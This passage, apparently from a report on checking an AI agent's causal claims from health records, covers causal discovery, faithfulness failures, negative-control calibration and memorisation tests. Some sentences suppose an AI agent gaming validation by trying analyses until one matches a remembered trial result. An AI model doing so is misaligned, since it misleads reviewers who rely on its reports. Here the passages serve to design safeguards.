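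PC's output is correct only under three main assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition, which says that each variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are fixed. Another is that the data include every common cause of any two variables in the graph, so PC doesn't solve unmeasured confounding. If nobody recorded frailty, for example, PC could link drug D to dementia even if the drug has no effect on dementia. A related algorithm, FCI, doesn't assume that every common cause was measured, and it can mark a link as possibly due to a hidden one.

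The remaining assumption, which FCI also needs, is faithfulness. It means that every statistical independence in the data follows from the structure of the causal graph, rather than from effects that cancel each other out.

### An effective drug that looks like a consequence

Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, the illness does harm, and the drug reduces that harm. On a scale where each variable has a standard deviation of 1, one extra unit of severity raises the dose by 0.8 and directly raises harm by 0.6, while one extra unit of dose lowers harm by 0.75. The overall relationship between severity and harm is

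0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0.

The sicker patients are no worse off than the others, because the extra drug exactly makes up for the extra illness. Severity and harm are therefore uncorrelated, although severity affects harm in two ways.

PC finds this independence in step 2 and deletes the link between severity and harm. The other links survive. Severity and dose have a correlation of 0.8, while dose and harm have a correlation of −0.27, or −0.45 with severity held fixed. That leaves a trio with dose in the middle, and PC separated severity from harm without holding dose fixed. Step 3 therefore points both arrows at dose:

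severity → dose ← harm.

According to this graph, harm causes the dose, so changing the dose would not affect harm. A drug that works well therefore appears to be a result of the outcome it prevents.

No independence test can expose the mistake. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, notes that when two paths in a triangle cancel, the false graph satisfies faithfulness. A conservative version of PC marks a trio of variables as ambiguous if the evidence for a collider is inconsistent, but here the evidence is consistent. Severity and harm are independent overall and have a correlation of 0.37 when dose is held fixed, as they could if dose really were their shared effect. FCI does slightly better, since it would leave open whether harm causes the dose or the two share a hidden cause, but it would still rule out any effect of dose on harm.

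The missing link would also mislead an agent that uses the graph only to choose its adjustments. Because the graph shows no effect of severity on harm, the agent would not adjust for severity. It would then estimate the drug's effect as −0.27 instead of −0.75, missing almost two-thirds of the benefit.

PC added arrowheads only because it wrongly removed a link when the effects cancelled. Otherwise, it would have kept all three links and added no arrowheads, because six different graphs with those links fit the data equally well.

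The parts of a graph therefore deserve different amounts of trust. Spirtes and Zhang explain which assumptions each part requires, supposing that the independence tests themselves give the right answers:

| Part of the graph | Assumptions it needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A link that remains | Markov condition, no hidden common causes | Both remaining links are real |
| A missing link | The same, plus faithfulness | Severity does affect harm |
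| An arrowhead from step 3 | The same, plus faithfulness | The arrow from harm to dose is backwards |

Contraceptive pills are a standard medical example of opposing effects. *When Dependence Disappears* (2026), a philosophy paper on faithfulness, recounts that the pill directly raises the risk of thrombosis (a blood clot in a vessel) but lowers it by preventing pregnancies, which also raise the risk. If the two effects balanced in a population, pill use and thrombosis would be independent.

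### Nearly cancelling is enough

Exact cancellation requires a coincidence. If the direct effect of severity on harm were 0.62 rather than 0.60, severity and harm would have a correlation of 0.02, and faithfulness would hold. But PC has to detect that correlation in a finite sample. With 1,000 patients, a test at the usual 5% threshold would detect it about 10% of the time. In the other 90% of samples, PC would delete the link and draw the same backwards arrow. Detecting the correlation 80% of the time would take nearly 20,000 patients.

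The usual defence of faithfulness is a theorem that effects have zero probability of cancelling exactly if their values are chosen at random. The three effects in the example can take any values in a three-dimensional space, and those that cancel exactly form a surface within it. A surface has no volume, so mathematicians say that the cancelling values have "measure zero". Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, compares exact cancellation to one child climbing out of a bath as another climbs in, with the water level never moving.

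Effects cancel exactly only on a surface with no volume, but the region close to that surface does have volume, and PC goes wrong there in practice. For any fixed set of effects that don't exactly cancel, PC's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Statisticians call this pointwise consistency. But the necessary sample size depends on how nearly the effects cancel, which the analyst doesn't know.

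A reviewer would want a method to be uniformly consistent, so that an analyst can name a sample size that keeps the chance of a serious error below, say, 5% whatever the true effects are. Spirtes and Zhang recount that James Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that no method has this property under the Markov condition and faithfulness alone, even if there are no hidden common causes. (The proof excludes methods that always answer "unknown".) However large the sample, some set of effects comes close enough to cancelling out to cause a serious error.

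### Stronger assumptions, and how often they fail

*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012), restores the guarantee by replacing faithfulness with strong faithfulness. Every correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero, whether or not other variables are held fixed, must exceed some threshold λ in absolute size. This rules out near-cancellation as well as exact cancellation. Under this assumption, PC is uniformly consistent even if nobody knows the time order of the variables, as long as there are no hidden common causes.

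That is a lot to assume. A graph of ten variables has 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 sets of other variables to hold fixed, so up to 11,520 correlations must be either exactly zero or above λ. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, measured how often this fails. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each combination of size and density, with every effect drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The table shows their results for ten variables with two neighbours each on average. The middle column gives the approximate number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size λ.

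| Threshold λ | People needed | Share of graphs that violate strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | 78,000 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | 7.8 million | About 70% |

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is for any single arrow. One small correlation anywhere in the graph counts as a violation, even if it has nothing to do with the arrow under review. Some violations also come from weak effects rather than cancellation, and missing a tiny effect is usually forgivable. In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so nothing can cancel. Yet Uhler and colleagues prove that at least 61% of ten-variable trees violate the assumption at λ = 0.1, because one of the links is too weak.

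They therefore repeated the simulations without weak effects, requiring every effect to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size. This helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where many paths can offset each other. Counting only correlations between directly linked variables and limiting how many others the analyst holds fixed reduced the failures slightly. Health records are probably closer to the dense case, since age, frailty and wealth affect almost everything else in them.

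Spirtes and Zhang respond with a weaker assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness, which applies only to trios of variables that are all linked to each other. Roughly, the correlation between two of them must be at least k times the direct effect of one on the other. This allows a weak effect to come with a small correlation, but rules out strong effects that nearly cancel. In the example with 0.62, the correlation is about 3% of the direct effect, so the assumption holds if k is 0.03 and fails if k is 0.1.

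Under this assumption, Spirtes and Zhang obtain a uniform guarantee for the links and arrows that their modified algorithm reports. The algorithm treats a missing link as uninformative unless a further check confirms that the link is absent, and it may return "unknown" for the size of an effect. It also takes more computing and relies on tests with less statistical power. Spirtes and Zhang say it isn't clear that their weaker assumptions are substantially more likely to hold.

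Later simulations suggest that in dense graphs they are not. Wang (2023), in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*, generated 10,000 graphs with ten variables and between five and nine neighbours each, and looked for the largest k that every graph satisfied. The average was 1.65 × 10⁻⁷. You would need data on hundreds of trillions of people to distinguish a correlation that small from zero. This is a worst case over thousands of graphs, and a graph with no triangles satisfies the assumption automatically, but a guarantee that covers every dense graph is useless at any realistic sample size.

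For the severity example, k-triangle-faithfulness is just the assumption that the example doesn't occur. It helpfully clarifies what the analyst has to believe, but gives no reason to believe it about a particular drug.

### Why bodies and doctors produce cancellation

The measure-zero argument assumes that effect sizes are drawn at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, points out that rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers. People still encounter them constantly, because nobody chooses numbers at random from the number line.

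Bodies aren't random draws either, because animals whose internal chemistry swung with their surroundings tended to die, and the survivors have mechanisms that offset outside influences. Andersen's example is a group of sea slugs living in estuaries, where the water's saltiness varies enormously with the tides and seasons. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of pump in their muscle cells keep their internal salt balance steady. Their internal salt level is therefore independent of the water's over the whole range the slugs normally meet, even though the water affects their cells in several ways.

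Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that works much like a heater with a thermostat. The heater and the weather both directly affect the room temperature, and the heater responds to that temperature. Yet room temperature had a correlation of 0.002 with heater output and 0.043 with the weather, both within the range that chance produces in these simulations. Heater output and the weather had a correlation of −0.999, although neither acts on the other except through the room. From these correlations, the PC algorithm would link the heater to the weather and leave the room temperature unconnected.

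Collecting more data or slightly changing the controller's settings doesn't help, because a working controller produces the lack of correlation. Strictly speaking, PC doesn't apply here, since the heater and the room affect each other in a loop. But blood sugar readings in a health record aren't labeled as something the body regulates, so the same problem can go unnoticed there.

Doctors often counteract changes as a thermostat does, but deliberately. Steel quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that cancellation is common in medicine because people adjust treatments to offset unwanted effects. A doctor who gives sicker patients just enough extra drug to bring them level with everyone else produces the cancellation in the severity example.

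Near-cancellation can also arise without any balancing mechanism. *When Dependence Disappears* describes systems in which one variable raises another in some states and lowers it in others. In its toy example, predators affect the growth of prey in opposite directions depending on whether the ecosystem is collapsing or recovering. If the system spends equal time in each phase, pooled data show almost no relationship. Exact cancellation is probably rare, according to the paper, but a dependence too weak to detect causes the same problem. Models that include time lags help only partly if nobody recorded the system's state.

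### The case for relying on faithfulness anyway

Steel defends faithfulness against Cartwright's argument. He accepts that people and evolution often select for balance, but argues that this makes violations probable only when a population also meets a condition he calls homogeneity. He thinks populations in biology and social science rarely come close to meeting it. For example, a dose that exactly balances one patient's illness will be too much for another and too little for a third.

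This answer is reasonable if a health service sets one dosing rule for everybody. It is weaker if doctors adjust each patient's dose until the symptoms are under control, because the balancing then happens within each patient and differences between patients don't upset it. Steel also distinguishes strict violations from very near ones, and regards the near ones as more complicated. Near violations are enough to cause trouble for a reviewer with a few thousand records.

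Weinberger agrees that regulated systems routinely violate faithfulness but argues that this is mostly harmless, provided the graph describes the right time scale. A thermostat makes a room's average daily temperature independent of the weather, so a graph of daily averages can correctly leave out the arrow from weather to room temperature, but a minute-by-minute graph needs it. In earlier work, Weinberger defended using faithfulness in particular cases by appealing to general modelling assumptions, without claiming that it rarely fails.

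The point about time scale is a good one, but it limits what a graph can support. A graph of a body in its normal range may correctly show that some outside influence has no lasting effect on blood pressure. It doesn't show what would happen in a patient whose regulation has failed, or under a drug that disables the regulator, and those cases often matter in medicine. The defence also doesn't cover the severity example. The reviewer there wants to know what happens to a patient when a doctor changes the dose, and the graph is wrong about that.

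### Tests of algorithms and language models

Theory can't guarantee that an inferred graph is right, so it matters how well methods perform on graphs with known answers. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) compared three discovery algorithms, including PC, with three language models that proposed causal links from variable names and descriptions. They used 26 published graphs, several of them medical, with 8 to 70 variables each. For each graph, they generated artificial data, usually 10,000 rows per sample, and gave it to the algorithms but not to the language models.

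The algorithms together found 80% of the true links, compared with 60% for the language models. But the language models got the direction right for 96% of the links they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms. This is roughly what one would expect, since data can show that travel and tuberculosis are associated, and anyone who knows what the words mean can tell which comes first.

Kitson and Constantinou then averaged the two sources with equal weight. The table shows scores for six of the medical graphs. True arrows raise the score, false ones lower it, and a perfect score is 1.

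| Subject | Variables | Algorithms | Language models | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory diagnosis | 8 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Heart disease in newborns | 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Vaccine risks and benefits | 20 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Childhood diarrhoea | 28 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Patient monitoring | 37 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Liver disease | 70 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

Across all 26 graphs, the combination beat the better of its two sources 22 times, by 0.056 on average. That is a useful gain for very little money, and combining the two is sensible for a first sketch.

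The mistakes matter more to somebody reviewing a single arrow. Of the false links the language models proposed, 31% joined variables where one affects the other only through a third, and 30% joined variables that share a common cause. Only 7% were true links pointing the wrong way. The models were good at naming related variables but much worse at separating direct causes from confounding, so a language model's arrow from drug D to dementia would be poor evidence against the explanation that frailty affects both.

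The language models may also have memorized the answers. Some of these graphs have been public for decades and appear in many papers and software manuals. To disguise them, Kitson and Constantinou renamed the variables, so that "asia" in a well-known graph about lung disease became "endemic_travel". However, they gave another language model the true graph and the original paper and had it write the new names and descriptions, so its wording could have contained hints about the answers.

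Kitson and Constantinou checked for memorization afterwards by having a language model rate how recognizable each graph was and how strongly its descriptions suggested the causal structure. Both ratings correlated at most weakly with the gain from combining the two sources. This is mildly reassuring, but with 26 graphs a correlation would have to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also compared the ratings only with the gain from combining, whereas memorization would mainly raise the language models' own scores. They accept that memorization remains an important threat to their results. They used small, cheap models, and stronger ones might find links better but also have memorized more benchmarks.

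Another problem is that the reference graphs come from experts or literature reviews, so a language model trained on the same literature scores well by repeating it. Repeating the literature is fine for textbook relationships, but for a new claim the model can supply only what people already believe or a guess based on similar drugs.

The test was also easy for the algorithms because the artificial data contained no measurement errors, missing values or hidden common causes. Kitson and Constantinou say their study probably overestimates how well the algorithms would do on real data. Experiments offer a harder test. For example, a researcher can infer a graph from undisturbed cells, then switch off one gene at a time and see whether the predicted genes respond. Spirtes and Zhang cite work from 2010 in which experiments confirmed some of the effects inferred from biological data by methods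 of this kind. That result is encouraging, but a reviewer would need to know how many predictions the experimenters tested.

### What to ask for before trusting an arrow

The time order of the variables is the most useful thing to demand. In the three-variable case, Uhler and colleagues show that knowing the order removes the faithfulness problem, because the analyst no longer has to test every possible combination. If severity comes before dose and dose before harm, the analyst only needs to test how severity and dose are each linked with harm while holding the other fixed. In the severity example, those correlations are 0.37 and −0.45, which are easy to detect with 1,000 patients, and an ordinary regression would recover the true effect of −0.75.

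PC deletes the link between severity and harm before it sets the direction of any arrows, so forbidding arrows that point back in time isn't enough. The log should show that the agent used time order to choose its tests. For drug D, diagnosis dates can't establish that order, because reverse causation remains possible. Time order also doesn't account for hidden common causes.

The agent should also rerun the algorithm on many random resamples of the records and report how often each link and each arrowhead appears. In Kitson and Constantinou's study, the direction of nearly 20% of links varied substantially between runs, even with 10,000 rows of clean data per sample. An arrow that appears in only half the runs is very weak evidence of direction. But an arrow that nearly always appears can still be wrong. If severity and harm cancel exactly, about 95% of fresh samples will produce the same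 backwards arrow, because a test at the 5% threshold correctly finds no correlation 95% of the time.

The agent should state the assumptions behind each link that the claim depends on. For an arrow from drug D to dementia, it would list the common causes it measured, the ones it couldn't measure, and whether the direction came from the data, dates or a language model. It should do the same for any missing link it used to justify not adjusting for a variable. If the agent left out frailty because the graph showed no link between frailty and dementia, a clinician can see at once that the missing link is implausible.

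Only an intervention on one of the opposing paths can directly expose a cancellation. If researchers randomize doses, severity no longer affects the dose. In the example, the correlation between severity and harm would then rise from 0 to 0.46, and each extra unit of dose would lower harm by 0.75. A hospital that gave every patient the same dose would also break this path and reveal the effect of severity, but not the effect of the drug, because the dose wouldn't vary.

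A regulated system can also hide the effect of an experiment. Opening a window in a heated room may leave the temperature unchanged because the heater makes up for the lost heat. To see the window's effect, an experimenter has to turn off the heater. Andersen adds that the measurements must be fast enough. If a process returns to balance within 50 milliseconds, an instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds can miss the disturbance entirely. Designing such an experiment requires some knowledge of the mechanism, so the agent should name the compensating path it suspects and say how an experimenter could block it.

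## Testing the system on questions with known answers

The checks so far look for particular faults in drug D's analysis, such as too many tests or a badly chosen start of follow-up, but they don't measure how far off the finished estimate is likely to be. A reviewer can measure that without knowing whether drug D works, by having the agent run the same analysis on questions with known answers and checking how often the results are wrong and in which direction.

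More analyses of drug D can't replace this test. Each estimate is the sum of the drug's effect and the bias, so even a hundred of them reveal only the sum. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an analyst knows nothing about the bias, observational studies add nothing to the result of a randomized experiment. Trying to learn the average bias from those same studies makes matters worse, because the stated uncertainty shrinks while the estimate remains the same as the experiment's. Studies of a treatment with no effect solve this problem, since any effect they find must be error.

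### Choosing the questions

A negative control is a treatment and outcome pair known to be causally unrelated. For drug D, the agent could replace dementia with ingrown toenails, or replace the drug with one known not to affect dementia. One study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis also tested a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy, none of which should cause it. Two of the three had statistically significant associations with multiple sclerosis, which suggests that the study was biased.

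That example comes from Schuemie's *Method Validity*, a chapter in the handbook of OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an international network that runs the same analyses on many health databases. The chapter recommends 50 to 100 negative controls. For each one, the treatment must neither cause nor prevent the outcome, and the data must contain enough cases. The controls shouldn't be near-copies of each other, and they need some potential for bias. The last digit of a social security number has no effect on dementia, but any method would pass a test that used it because nothing confounds it.

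For drug D, a reviewer should ask for tests that change the outcome and tests that change the drug. Immortal time makes a drug look protective against every outcome, even ingrown toenails, so changing the outcome will expose it. Changing the outcome won't expose reverse causation, because dementia can make people miss appointments for years before the diagnosis and an ingrown toenail doesn't. To detect that problem, the agent has to test unrelated drugs against dementia. If the agent chooses its adjustments afresh for each question, it must do the same for the control questions, preferably without being told which ones they are.

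A system that always answered "no effect" would pass every negative control, so the reviewer also needs positive controls, where the effect is real. Good ones are scarce because the exact size of the effect is seldom known, and once doctors know that a drug causes harm, they prescribe it more carefully, which changes the data. OHDSI therefore makes synthetic positive controls by adding simulated cases to a negative control. If 100 drug users had ingrown toenails, adding another 100 cases among them would double the risk. To imitate a protective drug, the agent could instead add 25% more cases to the comparison group, which would give a true risk ratio of 0.80.

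OHDSI's software uses patients' recorded characteristics to predict who is likely to have the outcome and places the added cases accordingly, because placing them at random would dilute the confounding. The software can reproduce only the confounding that the records capture, so this test is somewhat too easy.

### How published designs performed

In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) tried the method on designs from two respected papers. The first paper used a cohort design to compare patients taking isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, with other tuberculosis patients, and linked the drug to acute liver injury. The second linked antidepressants to bleeding in the upper gut, using two designs. A case–control analysis compared earlier prescriptions in people who had and hadn't bled, and a self-controlled analysis compared the same person's time on and off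 the drug.

The team rebuilt each analysis in a substitute database, choosing the antidepressant sertraline for the bleeding question. The results were similar to the originals, all with p below 0.001. The team then ran the same designs on drugs with no known link to the outcome. A drug qualified only if its US label and a reference book on drug-induced diseases did not list the outcome for it, and no studies reported that it caused the outcome.

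| Design | Typical ratio for unrelated drugs | Controls significant before calibration | After calibration | Calibrated p-value for the original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort, isoniazid | 0.95 | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 0.01 |
| Case–control, sertraline | 2.5 | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled, sertraline | 2.2 | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 0.84 |

At the usual threshold, about 5% of the controls should have been significant. In the case–control design, a drug with no effect on bleeding typically appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by 2.5. Sertraline's odds ratio was 2.2, slightly lower than that of a typical drug with no effect. The cohort design had almost no bias on average, but its individual errors were large in both directions.

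Even small biases can make null effects look significant. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, the typical error was only about 6%, yet 10 of 22 negative controls were significant before calibration, even at a threshold of 0.00625, and none were afterward.

Schuemie and colleagues also collected effect estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies, 82% of which were statistically significant. After calibration only 38% were, so they concluded that at least 54% of the significant findings would no longer be significant. But they hadn't run negative controls for those studies. Instead, they assumed that biases average zero on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is milder than the bias in any of their three examples. They also warn that each database needs its own calibration, which applies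 to the 54% estimate too.

### Calibrating drug D

An ordinary significance test assumes that when a drug has no effect, its estimate on the logarithmic scale differs from zero only by chance. Empirical calibration also accounts for bias. It treats the bias in each analysis as a draw from a bell curve and uses the negative controls to estimate the curve's average and spread. The controls' estimates also contain chance error, which the software subtracts before calculating the spread.

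For a useless drug, the estimate is then the sum of a bias and a chance error. Its average is the average bias. If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The test statistic is therefore

z = (estimate − average bias) ÷ √(spread of bias² + standard error²).

Setting the average and spread of the bias to zero reduces the test to the ordinary one. Adding patients shrinks the standard error but does not change the spread of the bias.

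Suppose the agent has repaired its design, still gets a hazard ratio of 0.80 for drug D, and now runs fifty negative controls. Their log hazard ratios have an average of −0.12 and a spread of 0.10 after the allowance for chance. A typical outcome that drug D doesn't affect therefore has a hazard ratio of 0.89, and about 95% of the biases would lie between 0.73 and 1.08. Drug D's estimate for dementia was −0.223 with a standard error of 0.067, so

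z = (−0.223 + 0.12) ÷ √(0.10² + 0.067²) = −0.86.

The p-value rises from 0.0009 to 0.39. Even with unlimited records it would fall only to about 0.30 if the estimate stayed the same.

The same numbers give an evidence ratio. If drug D has no effect, the estimate should fall around −0.12. If its true hazard ratio is 0.80, the estimate should fall around −0.223 − 0.12 = −0.343, because the bias adds to the real effect. The estimate is almost midway between these values, slightly nearer the one for no effect. Dividing the height of the bell curve for a real effect by the height of the curve for no effect at that point gives a ratio of about 0.88. Without any bias, the ratio would have been about 250.

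The claim therefore has about a 1.8% chance of being true, close to its base rate of 2%. The calculation starts from 2% rather than the earlier 10% because the 10% already included the low p-value as evidence. It also assumes that the bias would be the same size whether or not the drug works, an option that OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals* gives researchers. If the drug's true hazard ratio were 0.90, the value that fits best after calibration, the evidence ratio would be only 1.4.

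None of this refutes the claim. The calibrated hazard ratio is 0.90, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.14, so this analysis can't show whether drug D protects the brain, does nothing or does some harm. The calibration applies only to drug D. The other drugs in the agent's batch need their own controls because doctors choose patients differently for each one.

### Three objections, and how well the replies hold up

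The most serious objection is that the controls may not be confounded in the same way as the claim. *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) found that calibrated tests are too cautious when the assumptions about bias are mildly wrong, and can let through too many false positives when those assumptions are badly wrong. Because nobody knows how wrong the assumptions are in real data, Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen called routine calibration premature and preferred to report chance error and systematic error separately.

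*Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, a reply by Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, argues that the critics' simulations were unrealistic. In one of them, every control had a strong bias, with an average odds ratio of 3, while the claim had almost none. A sensible researcher who saw such controls would abandon the design. Real controls vary far more, and their biases need only come from the same range as the claim's. To support this, the team calibrated each control against all the others, which usually brought false positives down to about 5%. But they concede that they have no evidence that this works for claims outside the set of controls, which are the claims a reviewer cares about.

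In a later OHDSI project, calibration apparently failed to correct one result. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) compared 17 depression treatments in four insurance databases and produced 17,718 hazard ratios, calibrated with 52 negative controls and synthetic positive ones. The results agreed with four of five findings from randomized trials. The exception was bupropion, which causes fewer sexual problems than several other antidepressants in trials but was associated with more in three of the databases. In one of these, the calibrated hazard ratio for reduced libido was 1.43 compared with sertraline, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.89. Doctors recommend bupropion to patients who already have sexual problems, and controls such as ingrown nails and Lyme disease can't reveal that preference.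 Similarly, doctors may avoid drug D in patients whose memory is starting to fail.

It is also hard to certify that a control has no effect. Usually the only evidence is that nobody has found one. That is reasonable evidence for an old drug and a common disease, but worthless for a new drug. A few mistakes shouldn't matter much among fifty or a hundred controls. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the controls into a valid majority and an invalid minority, then calibrates with the majority. In simulations with 10% to 30% of the controls invalid, this usually kept false positives near 5%, while the standard method often didn't. However, the method counts controls with leftover confounding as invalid. If drug D's claim suffers from the same confounding as that minority, the method discards the most informative controls.

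The remaining drawback of calibration is that it reduces statistical power, making real effects harder to detect. With drug D's bias and precision, the ordinary test would detect 96% of drugs with a true hazard ratio of 0.80, and the calibrated test only 46%. But the ordinary test would also give a significant result for 48% of useless drugs, compared with 5% for the calibrated test. A significant result is therefore about twice as likely for a drug with the real effect as for a useless one before calibration, and about nine times as likely afterwards.

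In their 2016 reply, Schuemie and colleagues say that the loss of power reveals a weakness in the design, and they give a convincing example. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, the controls were so scattered that no ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could reach significance, however many patients the study included. After the researchers matched patients on their recorded characteristics, most of the bias disappeared and calibration barely changed the p-values. If the controls for drug D give bad results, the best response is likewise to improve the comparison. The agent should then test the new version on fresh controls, because otherwise it could keep adjusting the design until the old ones happened to look good.

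### Publishing the diagnostics before the results

An analyst who has seen an exciting result can find a reason to excuse a failed check. To prevent this, the OHDSI network tries to settle its methods first. Its founding chair, George Hripcsak, explains in Columbia University's *AI Didn’t Create the Medical Research Crisis—But It’s Scaling It* (2025) that it files its analysis plan and publishes its diagnostics before anyone looks at the results. The researchers stop if the diagnostics fail and otherwise publish the result, even if it is inconclusive.

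Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective study validity diagnostics*, tested this practice on 11,716 negative-control analyses of blood pressure drugs. Before any filtering, 15.2% of the 95% intervals wrongly excluded "no effect", about three times the expected 5%. Only 13.9% of the analyses passed all five diagnostics, but their error rate was 3.9%.

Nearly all of the improvement came from a rule about overlap, which required at least half the patients to have characteristics that made either drug a plausible choice. This rule alone cut the error rate to 4.7%, while the rule based on negative controls alone cut it only to 14.3%. The negative-control rule requires the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, to be below 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. Drug D's analysis would pass easily at about 0.13, even though the drug's apparent benefit disappears after calibration.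 A limit of 0.25 is useful for checking claims that a drug doubles a risk, but it is too loose for claims of a 20% reduction.

The test also can't show how many real effects the filter discards, because the true answer to every question was "no effect". Conover and colleagues argue that the filter would reduce missed effects by relabelling the analyses it discards as "inestimable". That label is more accurate than "no effect", but it doesn't help a patient who might have benefited from the treatment.

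A single-centre study had found that people taking semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, had 4.28 times the risk of a form of sudden vision loss. Cai, Hribar and colleagues used this procedure to follow up the finding in 14 databases, with 97 negative controls, in *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* (2025). Only eight databases passed the diagnostics for comparing semaglutide with other drugs, and ten passed for comparing patients' time on and off it. For each analysis, they reported effect estimates only from the databases that passed. They concluded that semaglutide was associated with a small increase in risk, well below the earlier figure.

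### When the model already knows the answer

Trials provide another set of known answers. A reviewer can ask the agent to estimate an effect from health records and compare its estimate with the trial's, as RCT-DUPLICATE did with human analysts. But a language model's training data may include the trial report, so the model could repeat the result, or try several analyses and keep the one that matches.

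In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) tested oci-agent, a system built at Netflix, on the economist Robert LaLonde's study of a US job-training programme, a standard test of causal methods since the 1980s. In a randomized experiment, the training raised participants' 1978 earnings by $1,794 on average. To make an observational version, analysts replace the experiment's control group with much better-off people from one of two national surveys. A simple comparison then suggests that the training lowered earnings by $15,205 or $8,498, depending on the survey. The agent has to correct for the differences between the groups and recover the $1,794.

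The $1,794 figure appears throughout the economics literature, so the team disguised the data. They resampled the rows, renamed the columns, and raised or lowered the trained workers' earnings by a fixed amount so that the true effect was no longer $1,794. An agent that analyzed the data would change its estimate to match the shift instead of repeating the published figure. When the model had the data in its prompt, its estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of shift and were almost never close to $1,794.

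This is good evidence against simple recitation, and the method would carry over easily to medicine. A reviewer could rename the drugs in an old trial's emulation and use simulated cases to change the true effect. The slope of 0.8 leaves some doubt, because a perfect analyst would have a slope of 1, and either ordinary error or a slight bias towards the remembered number could explain the gap. Chou and colleagues also ran this check on a simpler setup than the full system, which adds tested statistical software and a fixed template.

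The model passed the recitation test but was still inaccurate. When it wrote its own analysis code for the disguised data, its error was often larger than the effect itself. The full system had a median error of 19% with one survey and 52% with the other. In the harder case, a second AI component that reviews the analysis withheld certification in 19 of 20 runs because the trained workers had too little in common with the survey group. This may be the most useful result for a reviewer, who needs to know when not to trust an estimate.

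Trials reported after the model's training cutoff offer a cleaner test, because the model is less likely to have read their results. The agent would file its estimate before the results come out, and the reviewer would compare the two later. The agent could still have seen the answer, since conference talks and interim results may have appeared before the cutoff, developers sometimes update a model after its stated cutoff, and an agent with web access can look up the results. The reviewer therefore needs the agent's search log as well as the cutoff date.

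A model can also predict a trial's result correctly without using any health records. If trials of similar drugs have all found no difference, it can predict the same for the next one and will probably be right. The reviewer should ask the same model to predict each result without the data, and give the analysis credit only for doing better than those predictions. The test is also slow. It takes about 40 trials to show that an agent agrees with trials 80% of the time rather than 60%, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time the results are in.

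### Correcting a new estimate with an old trial

Researchers can also use a finished trial to correct their estimate for a new claim. In a method called BenchExCal, they first emulate a finished trial of a drug and measure how far their estimate diverges from the trial's. They then use the same data and design to study the drug for a new purpose, and allow for a similar divergence in the new estimate. *TrialCalibre* (Habibdoust and Song, 2025) proposes automating the whole process with five AI agents, which would find a suitable trial, write the protocols, build the patient groups, judge whether the divergence carries over, and calculate the correction.

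One example of a benchmark is ONTARGET, a blood pressure trial that found a hazard ratio of 1.01, while the emulation of it found 0.83. If drug D's analysis were off by the same ratio, correcting it would raise the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.97, and almost none of the benefit would remain. But ONTARGET measured heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and there is little reason to expect the same bias for dementia. Unlike a single trial, fifty negative controls at least show how much the bias varies from one outcome to another.

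Memorization is a particular danger here because ONTARGET reported in 2008, and any current language model was probably trained on text about it. An agent that adjusted its emulation until it matched the published result would measure a divergence near zero and then apply almost no correction to the new claim. The proposal includes no safeguard against this.

TrialCalibre is still only a design, and Habibdoust and Song report no test of it. They list the hardest step, deciding whether a divergence carries over from one disease to another, as an open research problem. They plan to have the agents learn this judgment from experts' ratings, which would teach the agents to agree with experts, but no trial has shown whether the experts are right about drug D.

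## Looking for evidence that would fail for different reasons

Given the health records, the claim about drug D has roughly a 2% chance of being true, and more records of the same kind would hardly change that. The reviewer needs another kind of evidence, preferably one that doctors' prescribing habits can't distort. Epidemiologists use the term triangulation for combining results from several approaches whose main biases differ and are largely unrelated (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017, *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*). Any one approach may be wrong, but they would all give the same wrong answer only by coincidence.

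### Why a second analysis of the same records adds little

If a positive result turns up 50% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the result has an evidence ratio of 5. A second, independent positive result of the same quality raises the combined ratio to 25.

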